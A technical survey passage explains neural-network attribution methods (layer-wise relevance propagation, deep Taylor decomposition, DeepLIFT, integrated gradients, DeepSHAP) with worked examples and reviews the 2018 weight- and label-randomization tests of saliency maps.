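Bach and colleagues also explained a pretrained network's predictions on photographs, which it sorted into 1,000 classes, and judged the results mostly by eye. They compared the epsilon rule, with epsilon set to 0.01 and to 100, against the alpha-beta rule with alpha 2 and beta 1. The smaller epsilon gave the finest detail and the most negative relevance, and the alpha-beta maps were mostly positive. High scores went to a rooster's comb, a cat's fur, and the road under the cat, which resembled the fur in colour and texture. The maps for two pictures of toilet paper were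 uninformative, which they attributed to the network's low scores for that class.

They also addressed the suspicion that the maps merely traced edges. In a picture of a table lamp, the patterned wallpaper received only small scores despite its many strong edges. This is good evidence that the maps did more than trace edges, although it comes from a handful of images. It does not establish that the layers nearest the output influenced the maps, because features from early layers could also distinguish a lamp's outline from wallpaper.

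LRP can be applied beyond image networks, wherever a unit computes a function of a sum and each term in the sum depends on a single input. Bach and colleagues also used it on classifiers that count visual patterns, and *What is relevant in a text document?* used it to score the parts of a text for or against each possible topic. The attention layers of transformers do not fit this form because they multiply activations with one another, so researchers later developed separate rules for them.

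Bach and colleagues acknowledged that their rules were heuristic. They did not know whether dividing relevance in proportion to contributions followed from a more general principle, and they had no agreed way to measure a map's quality other than looking at it.

### Deriving the rules from Taylor expansions

Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to supply the principle. Its starting point is the first-order Taylor expansion, the linear approximation that Simonyan and colleagues made around the image itself. If one instead expands the logit around a root, an input $\tilde{x}$ with $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the constant term disappears and the rest splits into one term per pixel:

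$$f(x) \approx \sum_d \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\right|_{\tilde{x}} (x_d - \tilde{x}_d).$$

Ideally, the root $\tilde{x}$ is the same picture without the object. Montavon and colleagues imagined a photograph with a building blurred and the trees and sky unchanged. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ then contains only the building, and the gradient weights its pixels.

Searching for such a root in a deep network is slow and may fail. Bach and colleagues had also warned that the nearest root could look identical to the original picture, which would make the difference between the two uninformative. Montavon and colleagues therefore expanded each neuron's relevance separately, as a function of the layer below, where a root is much easier to find.

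They began with a network that adds up the outputs of one layer of ReLUs, $f = \sum_j a_j$. The activations cannot be negative, so the only root of this sum is the point where all of them are zero. Expanding around it gives each hidden neuron a relevance equal to its activation:

$$R_j = a_j = \max\left(0,\; \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\right).$$

This is now a function of the inputs, and one can expand it in turn. Montavon and colleagues required $b_j \le 0$, which guarantees a root, since the neuron is inactive when all inputs are zero. For an active neuron, they start at the actual input $x$ and move against some direction $v$ until the neuron's sum reaches zero. The root is $\tilde{x} = x - tv$, and the distance $t$ follows from

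$$\sum_i (x_i - t v_i)\, w_{ij} + b_j = 0 \quad \Rightarrow \quad t = \frac{R_j}{\sum_i v_i w_{ij}}.$$

Along the way, the slope with respect to input $i$ stays at $w_{ij}$. Multiplying the slope by the change $x_i - \tilde{x}_i = t v_i$ gives that input's share, and adding the shares from all neurons gives its relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Each choice of direction produces a propagation rule. Moving all inputs toward zero, with $v_i = x_i$, gives LRP-0 without the bias in the denominator. The z+ rule reduces only the inputs with positive weights, so $v_i = x_i$ where $w_{ij} > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. This rule suits hidden layers because inputs that start non-negative stay non-negative all the way to the root.

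The first layer receives pixels, which may be negative after preprocessing. If any real number is a valid input, one can take the shortest route to a root, which runs along the weights themselves. With $v_i = w_{ij}$, this gives the w² rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'j}^2}\, R_j.$$

Here the image affects the result only through the relevances $R_j$. If pixels have a lowest value $\ell_i \le 0$ and a highest value $u_i \ge 0$, the shortest route may leave the permitted range. One can then lower the pixels with positive weights toward $\ell_i$ and raise those with negative weights toward $u_i$. The result is the bounded-input rule, written $z^{\mathcal{B}}$:

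$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij} - \ell_i w_{ij}^+ - u_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} \left( x_{i'} w_{i'j} - \ell_{i'} w_{i'j}^+ - u_{i'} w_{i'j}^- \right)}\, R_j.$$

The neuron with contributions 3 and −2 shows how much depends on the root. Suppose its inputs are (3, 2), its weights are (1, −1) and its bias is zero. Its sum is $x_1 - x_2 = 1$, and each search ends at a point where the two inputs are equal:

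| Rule | Root | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 3 | −2 |
| z+ | (2, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| w² | (2.5, 2.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bounded input, range 0 to 3 | (2.25, 2.25) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last two rules give positive relevance to the second input even though it lowers the neuron's sum. Its actual value of 2 is below the root values of 2.5 and 2.25, and a lower value helps the neuron stay active. All four divisions are exact for this neuron, so the expansion alone does not determine which one to use. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) made this freedom in choosing roots a central objection to the theory.

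Montavon and colleagues narrowed the choice by requiring maps to be "consistent", meaning that they conserve relevance and contain no negative values. LRP-0 fails the second condition, while the other three rules meet both. Ruling out negative values means assuming that no pixel counts against the class. It also guarantees that every score is zero when the output is zero, whereas LRP-0 could produce positive and negative scores that cancel.

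The assumption matters for the earlier logit $f = h_1 - h_2$, where each hidden neuron passes on one input. At (2, 1), LRP-0 gives (2, −1) and the z+ rule gives (1, 0). If the last-layer weight on $h_2$ changes from −1 to −1.5, the LRP-0 scores become (2, −1.5) and the z+ scores become (0.5, 0). The z+ scores change only in overall scale, and rescaling the saliency map to a standard brightness range removes that difference.

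### From one layer to many

In a deeper network, a hidden neuron's relevance is no longer equal to its activation, so the derivation needs another step. If the layer above has used the z+ rule, neuron $k$ has the relevance

$$R_k = a_k \cdot \sum_l \frac{w_{kl}^+ R_l}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'l}^+}.$$

Montavon and colleagues argued that the second factor depends only weakly on the activations further down and treated it as a constant. The relevance is then a constant times a ReLU neuron's activation, so the one-layer derivation applies again. The resulting method uses the z+ rule in every layer except the first, where it uses the w² or bounded-input rule. They also trained a small additional model to predict each hidden neuron's relevance, which avoids treating the factor as a constant. On digits, the two methods produced maps of similar quality, so they used the simpler first method for large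 networks.

The z+ rule already belonged to the alpha-beta family. Montavon and colleagues considered this the main result because the theory now provided settings that Bach and colleagues had chosen by trial. The justification is weaker for trained networks than for the one-layer case because of the constant factor and because ordinary networks have positive biases. Montavon and colleagues treated these biases as additional neurons that could absorb relevance.

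They tested the theory on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. A network with 400 hidden neurons had to output 100 if one of the digits was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The other digit, from 4 to 9, was a distraction. All the methods they compared placed most of the relevance on the correct digit. The maps from squared gradients were incomplete and put some relevance on the empty border, those from the w² rule were blurred, and those from the bounded-input rule covered the digit completely and aligned well with it. Plots of total relevance against the network's output showed that relevance was conserved, which the rules guarantee by construction.

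Montavon and colleagues then applied the recipe to two large image classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogLeNet. The maps marked a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head and both frogs in another picture, and they left out most of the grass behind a motorcycle. With alpha set to 2 and beta to 1, the older rules worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse maps on GoogLeNet and much negative relevance on digits. Deep Taylor decomposition needed no tuning, and its maps looked similar in every case. The older rules did produce sharper maps that put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, and Montavon and colleagues could not yet explain why.

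They considered the similarity between different networks' maps a strength of the method. Two good classifiers may rely on the same parts of a photograph, but a rule that barely responds to the later layers would also produce similar maps for both. Replacing the later layers' weights, or computing a map for a second class in the same photograph, would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the experiments with CaffeNet and GoogLeNet included neither test.

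## DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, 2016 to 2017

The small saturated network computes $y = 1 - h$, where $h = \max(0, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$ is the activation of its hidden neuron. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and LRP-0 attributes all of it to a bias. The rule uses only the network's values for that one input, where the hidden neuron is inactive and contributes nothing to the output. But the neuron is inactive because of the inputs. If both were 0, $h$ would be 1 and the output would be 0. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients capture this effect by comparing the input with a reference, a second input that represents the absence of signal. They divide the difference between the two outputs among the input features.

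### Differences and multipliers

DeepLIFT runs the network forward twice, once on the actual input and once on the reference. Every neuron $t$ then has an activation and a reference activation $t^0$, and the method works with the difference $\Delta t = t - t^0$. If the neurons $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are enough to compute $t$, Shrikumar and colleagues require their contributions to add up to that difference:

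$$\sum_i C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t.$$

They call this requirement summation-to-delta. It resembles conservation in LRP, except that biases cannot absorb any of the total. A bias has the same value in both forward passes, so it cancels out of every difference.

The backward pass carries multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change that produced it,

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x},$$

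which makes it the counterpart of a derivative for changes of finite size. Like derivatives, multipliers combine by a chain rule. If inputs $x_i$ feed hidden neurons $y_j$, which feed an output $z$, then

$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta z} = \sum_j m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}\, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta y_j}.$$

This rule preserves the total, as we can see by multiplying both sides by $\Delta x_i$ and summing over all inputs. The contributions to each $y_j$ add up to $\Delta y_j$, so the right-hand side becomes $\sum_j \Delta y_j\, m_{\Delta y_j \Delta z}$, which equals $\Delta z$. It is therefore enough to define multipliers for single steps and combine them in one backward pass.

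### The Linear and Rescale rules

For a weighted sum $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the difference is $\Delta z = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$, so the Linear rule uses the weight $w_i$ as the multiplier. A ReLU has only one input, its sum $z$, which must therefore receive the whole difference in the output. The Rescale rule sets the multiplier to the ratio of the two differences:

$$m_{\Delta z \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z} = \frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0}.$$

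When $z$ is very close to $z^0$, the ratio approaches the ordinary derivative, and using the derivative instead avoids dividing by a tiny number.

In the saturated network, a reference of (0, 0) gives these values:

| | Reference | Input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden sum | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Hidden activation | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5, although its gradient at this input is 0. The weights before and after it are both −1, so each input has a multiplier of (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 and receives a score of 0.5.

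Rescale also removes the jump in attribution at a ReLU's threshold. For $\max(0, x - 10)$ with a reference of $x = 0$, moving $x$ to 10.01 raises the ReLU's input by 10.01 and its output by 0.01. The multiplier is therefore 0.01 / 10.01, and $x$ receives an attribution of 0.01, compared with 10.01 under gradient times input.

For a whole network, the multipliers form the same kind of product as the gradient:

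$$W_1^T D_1\, W_2^T D_2 \cdots W_{n-1}^T D_{n-1}\, W_n^T v_k.$$

The diagonal matrix $D_l$ contains the ratios for layer $l$. For ReLUs these ratios lie between 0 and 1, whereas the gradient's mask contains only 0s and 1s. The weights keep their signs, so negative evidence from the later layers can reach the inputs. In the network with $f = h_1 - h_2$, guided backpropagation gave (1, 0) for any negative weight on $h_2$. Rescale gives (2, −1) at the input (2, 1), and changing the weight from −1 to −5 changes the scores to (2, −5). Sixt and colleagues found in 2020 that DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method they tested whose maps depended on the later layers.

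### RevealCancel

Rescale can still give all the credit to one of two inputs that the output needs together. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network that computes the smaller of two non-negative numbers:

$$h = \max(0,\; i_1 - i_2), \qquad o = i_1 - h = \min(i_1, i_2).$$

At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the hidden sum is 2 and the ReLU's multiplier is 1. The first input contributes 3 to the output directly and −3 through the hidden neuron, for a total of 0. The second contributes −1 to the hidden neuron and therefore 1 to the output. The scores are (0, 1), although the output would be 0 if the first input were 0.

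The problem is that $i_2$ lowers the hidden activation only because $i_1$ has raised it. If $i_1$ were 0, the neuron would be inactive with or without $i_2$. The RevealCancel rule accounts for this by treating the positive and negative parts of the sum separately. Let $\Delta z^+$ be the total of the positive contributions to the neuron's sum and $\Delta z^-$ the total of the negative ones. The effect of the positive part on the output is the average of its effect when added first and its effect when added after the negative part:

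$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\big].$$

The negative part has the matching formula,

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^-) - f(z^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(z^0 + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - f(z^0 + \Delta z^+)\big],$$

and the two multipliers are $\Delta y^+/\Delta z^+$ and $\Delta y^-/\Delta z^-$.

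At (3, 1) the parts are 3 and −1. The positive part has an effect of 3 when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so $\Delta y^+ = 2.5$. The negative part has an effect of 0 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so $\Delta y^- = -0.5$. The first input receives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and the second receives 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

Like the z+ rule, RevealCancel separates positive from negative contributions, but it keeps both. For a ReLU, its two multipliers are never negative, and each multiplies a weight that keeps its sign. Shrikumar and colleagues do not recommend RevealCancel in every case. If a neuron's sum stays below its threshold and reflects only noise, Rescale gives its inputs scores of zero, while RevealCancel may give them positive and negative scores that cancel.

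They also advise attributing a logit rather than a probability. Suppose the output is a sigmoid, which squeezes $x_1 + x_2$ into the range from 0 to 1, and the reference is (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. At (100, 0) the first input receives 0.5, but at (100, 100) it has to share the same 0.5 and receives only 0.25. Its contribution to the logit is 100 in both cases. In a classifier with several classes, an input that raises every logit equally has no effect on the probabilities. For such networks they subtract the average over all classes. If $C_k$ is an input's contribution to the logit of class $k$, and there are $n$ classes, the adjusted contribution is

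$$C'_k = C_k - \frac{C_1 + \dots + C_n}{n}.$$

This leaves only what distinguishes a class from the others.

### Tests on digits and simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the scores on a digit classifier that had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer and was 99.2% accurate. They used the scores to choose which pixels to erase to turn one digit into another. To turn an 8 into a 3, they subtracted each pixel's score for 3 from its score for 8 and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They then measured how far the network's log-odds moved from 8 towards 3 over 1,000 test images.

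RevealCancel did best, and using Rescale on some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients, with either 5 or 10 intervals, performed about as well as gradient times input. The researchers inferred from this that saturation and threshold effects are uncommon on these digits. Guided backpropagation separated the classes poorly. The task tests class sensitivity as well as faithfulness, because a method that produces identical maps for 8 and 3 gives no basis for choosing which pixels to erase. One limitation is that erased pixels are set to 0, which was also the reference for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, so the test measures the kind of change their scores describe.

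Proteins that regulate genes bind to short patterns in DNA called motifs, so a network trained to predict binding should rely on them. Shrikumar and colleagues tested the first version of DeepLIFT on DNA sequences in which they knew where the evidence was. They trained a network to distinguish 200-letter sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from sequences containing only one of the two. The network reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.907, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the example they plotted, DeepLIFT marked both patterns, while gradient times input missed GATA.

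In the 2017 simulation, a quarter of the sequences contained motifs for the protein GATA1 only, a quarter for TAL1 only, a quarter for both and a quarter for neither, with up to three copies of each motif at random positions. The network had three outputs, which predicted whether both motifs were present, whether GATA1's was, and whether TAL1's was. A good attribution method should give TAL1 motifs low scores for the GATA1 output. For the output that predicts both, it should give each motif a high score, especially when they occur together.

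Guided backpropagation times input failed on class sensitivity because it gave TAL1 motifs positive scores for the GATA1 output. Its scores for the combined output also did not rise when both motifs were present. With both this method and gradient times input, scores jumped once a motif match reached a certain strength and then hardly changed, much as the threshold example predicts. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches a score of zero or less for the combined output, even in sequences with both motifs, but RevealCancel never did. This fits the minimum example, because an output that requires two motifs behaves much like the smaller of two numbers. Combining RevealCancel in the fully connected layer with Rescale in the convolutional layers gave the cleanest scores. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that the convolutional neurons act as motif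 detectors and that their inputs are mostly noise when the neurons stay inactive.

### Integrated gradients

DeepLIFT changes the backward pass to take account of the reference. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, left the backward pass alone and evaluated the ordinary gradient at many inputs. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies it by the change in each feature:

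$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the saturated network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The gradient is (1, 1) until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and (0, 0) afterwards, so its average is 0.5 for each input. Each input changed by 1, so its attribution is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, the same as with Rescale.

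A program replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking that the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ and adding points if the total is off. Like SmoothGrad, the method averages true gradients, so its scores can depend on the last layer and on the class.

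Experiments that alter images cannot easily separate faults of the attribution from those of the network or the altered image, so Sundararajan and colleagues started from properties that any method should have:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If input and reference differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature receives a non-zero score |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature on which the function does not depend receives zero |
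| Completeness | The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable features with equal values in the input, and equal values in the reference, receive equal scores |

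The plain gradient fails sensitivity (a) when the output saturates. Among methods that integrate the gradient along a single path, only integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms, because any path other than the straight line treats some pair of interchangeable features unequally. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that other methods can also satisfy the axioms by averaging over several paths.

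"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applied integrated gradients to several models, including image classifiers, a model that grades eye disease, and a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. In one version of the molecular network, several atoms received identical scores although their neighbours differed. The scores were correct and pointed to a fault in the network, though someone had to examine the architecture to confirm it. The network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contributed equally.

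### When the methods coincide

A reference makes no difference to the scores in one important case. Ancona and colleagues proved that Rescale with an all-zero reference equals LRP-0 in a network without biases, provided that each nonlinear step returns 0 for an input of 0. In a ReLU network, both equal gradient times input. The reason is that without biases, an all-zero input makes every sum and activation zero. The Rescale multiplier is then

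$$\frac{f(z) - 0}{z - 0} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } z < 0, \end{cases}$$

which is the ReLU's ordinary slope. Every $D_l$ equals the mask $M_l$, and multiplying the resulting gradient by $x - 0$ gives gradient times input.

In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero reference also gives the same result as gradient times input and Rescale. Multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every sum by the same number, so the masks stay the same along the whole line from zero to $x$, and averaging the gradient doesn't change it. The network for $\min(i_1, i_2)$ has no biases, so all three methods give (0, 1) at (3, 1). The saturated network needs its bias of 1 to saturate. With a zero reference, the advantage of Rescale and integrated gradients over gradient times input therefore depends on the biases.

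In trained networks with biases, the methods can differ. Ancona and colleagues compared them by removing random sets of features from each input, with 100 sets of each size. They correlated the sum of the removed features' scores with the change in the output, and averaged the correlation over 1,000 inputs per dataset. No method they studied can match the change for sets of every size unless the network behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot represent interactions between features. Rescale and integrated gradients gave very similar results on most networks, and Ancona and colleagues concluded that Rescale is usually a good approximation of integrated gradients and faster to compute.

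The approximation failed in recurrent networks that multiply activations with one another. For example, the function $\max(0, x_1 - 1) \cdot \max(0, x_2)$ outputs 2 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0), so the scores should sum to 2. If the backward pass uses the product's ordinary gradient, Rescale gives each input a score of 2, for a total of 4. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT had a separate rule for products, in which each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's actual and reference values. This halves both scores, which corrects the total. Attention layers also multiply activations throughout, so later relevance rules for transformers had to address the same problem.

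### Two networks with the same function

Rescale satisfies completeness in ordinary feed-forward networks, but Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance. An appendix to *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives two networks as a counterexample:

$$f = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \max\big(0,\; \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big).$$

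The networks subtract 1 at different stages. Their inner sums differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0, so $f$ and $g$ are equal for every input. At (3, 1), both return 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the scores are:

| Method | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, bias left out of the denominator | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
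| LRP-0, bias included | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

In $f$, the outer sum rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the outer multiplier is 0.5, which halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In $g$, the multiplier is 2/3 for the first inner ReLU and 1 for the outer one, so the contributions are 2 and −1.

The chain rule gives the same gradient however a function is divided into steps, but ratios of finite differences may depend on the division when several inputs are combined. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale is equivalent to integrated gradients at each layer. Rescale therefore averages each layer's gradient along a straight line from that layer's reference activations to its actual ones. But in $g$, as the inputs move in a straight line, the first hidden neuron stays at 0 for a third of the way and then rises.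 The hidden activations do not follow a straight line, so combining the layers' averages gives a different result from averaging the whole network's gradient, as integrated gradients does.

The objection applies to only some forms of LRP. In a ReLU network, LRP-0 with the bias included equals gradient times input. Gradients depend only on the function, so the scores are the same for $f$ and $g$. They differ only if the rule leaves the bias out.

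Rescale also gives the same scores for some equivalent networks. For instance, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. The ratio at the ReLU stays the same and the changes to the weights cancel, so the scores do not change either. When equivalent networks do get different scores, whether this is an error depends on the purpose of the attribution. Someone who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs has no reason to accept different scores for the same function. But if the aim is to study how a particular network arrives at its output, the scores may need to reflect where the network subtracts the 1. A difference between the two networks is then not a fault in itself, although Rescale is not the only way to describe that process.

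Implementation invariance and sensitivity to later layers are separate requirements. An edge detector satisfies invariance but is insensitive to later layers, because it gives the same map for every network. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule depends on the last layer but violates invariance. The two requirements are compatible as long as later-layer sensitivity concerns only weight changes that alter the function the network computes.

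### Shapley values and DeepSHAP

The averaging in RevealCancel comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a group's earnings among its members. Each member receives the average amount that their arrival adds, over all orders in which the group could assemble. For an attribution, arriving means changing a feature from its reference value to its actual value. If $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ have their actual values, feature $i$ of $n$ receives

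$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

For $\min(i_1, i_2)$ at (3, 1), whichever input is added first contributes nothing and the other contributes 1, so Shapley values give each input 0.5, as RevealCancel does. Integrated gradients gives the full 1 to the smaller input, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought the choice between these answers was somewhat subjective. They also thought Shapley values had practical disadvantages. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be added in an enormous number of orders, and many of the mixtures of image and reference would look unlike anything in the training data.

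Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The conditions are that the scores account for the whole output, missing features receive a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases the feature's effect or leaves it the same. They showed that DeepLIFT approximates Shapley values if the features are independent, the network is close to linear, and the reference is the average input. Their method, Deep SHAP, computes Shapley values for small components of the network, converts them to multipliers, and combines the multipliers using DeepLIFT's chain rule.

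The approach mainly helps where DeepLIFT's rules were improvised, as with the maximum of several numbers. Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide 5 dollars among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, when only the best score determined the payment. The 2016 DeepLIFT rule gives all 5 dollars to the first man, while the Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0. People's answers agreed much better with the Shapley values, though this is evidence about people's sense of fairness rather than about neural networks. Scores closer to Shapley values also did better in the digit-erasing task, but that test used only 20 images.

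Koenen and Wright describe DeepSHAP as averaging DeepLIFT scores over many references, so that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output for those references. In their example, a network predicted 2,994 bicycle rentals for a cold day, 1,416 fewer than its average for the reference days. DeepSHAP divided this difference among the weather and calendar features, and temperature was one of the influential features.

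### Choosing the reference

An average over references still depends on which references are included. In the saturated network, for example, Rescale and integrated gradients give each input 0.5 with a reference of (0, 0). With a reference of (1, 0), they give both inputs 0, because the output is 1 at the reference and stays at 1 all the way to (1, 1). Averaging the two sets of scores gives each input 0.25. All three results are correct for the references used, so a set of scores means little unless one also knows the references.

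Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing a reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the network's output for the reference should be near zero and that the reference should contain no signal. The second condition is needed because a picture of a microscope with tiny, carefully chosen alterations might score zero for "elephant", but using it as the reference would mix traces of the microscope into the explanation.

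For photographs, they used a black image. A black pixel does not differ from this reference and always receives a score of 0, so the method misses the black ball, as gradient times input does. An image of random noise also contains no object, but they thought black might give cleaner pictures of edges. Koenen and Wright mention blurred copies of the photograph as another reasonable choice. A blurred copy keeps the broad areas of colour, so the scores mostly reflect the detail that blurring removes. If the network recognises a sunset by its colours, the scores may miss this evidence, which a black reference would reveal.

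What a zero reference represents depends on how the inputs are coded. In the digit experiments by Shrikumar and colleagues, zero was the background. Ancona and colleagues coded the background as −1 and the strokes as 1, so their zero reference was a uniform grey halfway between. The blank area inside the digit 0 can receive a score with the grey reference, because it differs from grey, but not with a blank one. Koenen and Wright note that attributions from gradient times input, LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can all change when one adds a constant to the inputs, even if the network compensates for it.

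DNA has no obvious blank input either. A network usually receives each letter as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT used zeros as the reference, after shifting the first layer's weights so that an all-zero input produced the average response to the four letters. For the 2017 simulation, Shrikumar and colleagues set every position of the reference to the letters' background frequencies, which were 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G. Real sequences are encoded only with 0s and 1s, so the network was not trained on inputs like this reference.

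They also obtained sensible results by using several shuffled copies of each sequence as references and averaging the scores. Each copy is a valid sequence with the same letters, but shuffling usually destroys the motifs, so the scores measure the effect of the letters' order. These scores would leave out any influence of the overall share of G and C, which is the same in every copy, whereas scores computed against the fixed background frequencies would include it.

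## Randomization tests and the failure of guided backpropagation, 2018

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues observed that researchers often chose among gradients, relevance rules and reference methods by how their maps looked. They proposed a test that doesn't require a known correct map. It replaces the network's learned weights with random values, recomputes the map for the same image, and compares it with the original. If the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned in training.

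### Replacing weights and labels

Cascading randomization starts with a map for the trained network, then replaces the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the logit layer down, until no trained weights remain. Each step produces a new map. In the early steps, the layers below the random ones still compute exactly what they did before, so any change in the map must come through the backward pass. These steps therefore directly test whether the map is sensitive to the later layers.

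In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained, to see how much each layer mattered by itself.

In the third test, Adebayo and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7, and trained a new network until it was more than 95% accurate on this training set. The network memorizes the arbitrary labels and does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps show nothing about the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues gave the example of a map for a CT scan that stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

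For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained to sort ImageNet images into 1,000 classes, and randomized it in 17 steps, one block of layers at a time. They also used small networks trained on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which contains grey pictures of clothing. On MNIST, a convolutional network was 99.2% accurate and a fully connected one 98.7%. They ran the label test only on these small networks. They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its extreme values cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

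They used four measures to compare two maps. The first two were Spearman rank correlations, one on the signed scores and one on their absolute values. Spearman correlation ranks the pixels in each map by score and compares the rankings, giving 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders. For the photographs, they added SSIM, the structural similarity index, and a correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each part of the map. To calibrate the measures, they compared maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four were within 0.005 of zero.

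### Which maps changed

The gradient maps changed when the later layers became random, and those of guided backpropagation hardly did. The comparison also included Grad-CAM, which works on the last convolutional layer. Each filter of that layer produces a coarse map $A^k$ of where its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each of these maps by the average gradient of the logit over its $Z$ positions, adds them up and keeps the positive part:

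$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Grad-CAM depends on the later layers through the gradient, and Adebayo and colleagues found that its maps also changed under randomization. But this finding depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

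Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail. It failed the randomization tests along with guided backpropagation.

When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still had positive scores on most of the digit. Someone who saw only the guided backpropagation map from this network could have found it plausible. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later argued that the choice of tasks confounds the results of these tests.

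Part of the original result came from a programming error. Adebayo and colleagues first reported that guided backpropagation's maps did not change at all, even when every layer was randomized. Sixt and colleagues repeated the test, got different maps, and confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug had kept the maps of both guided methods identical when the lower layers were randomized. In a correction published with their code, Adebayo and colleagues accept that randomizing the lower layers distorts the guided map. They maintain that the map does not respond to the higher layers, and that even a completely random network produces a map that looks much like the input.

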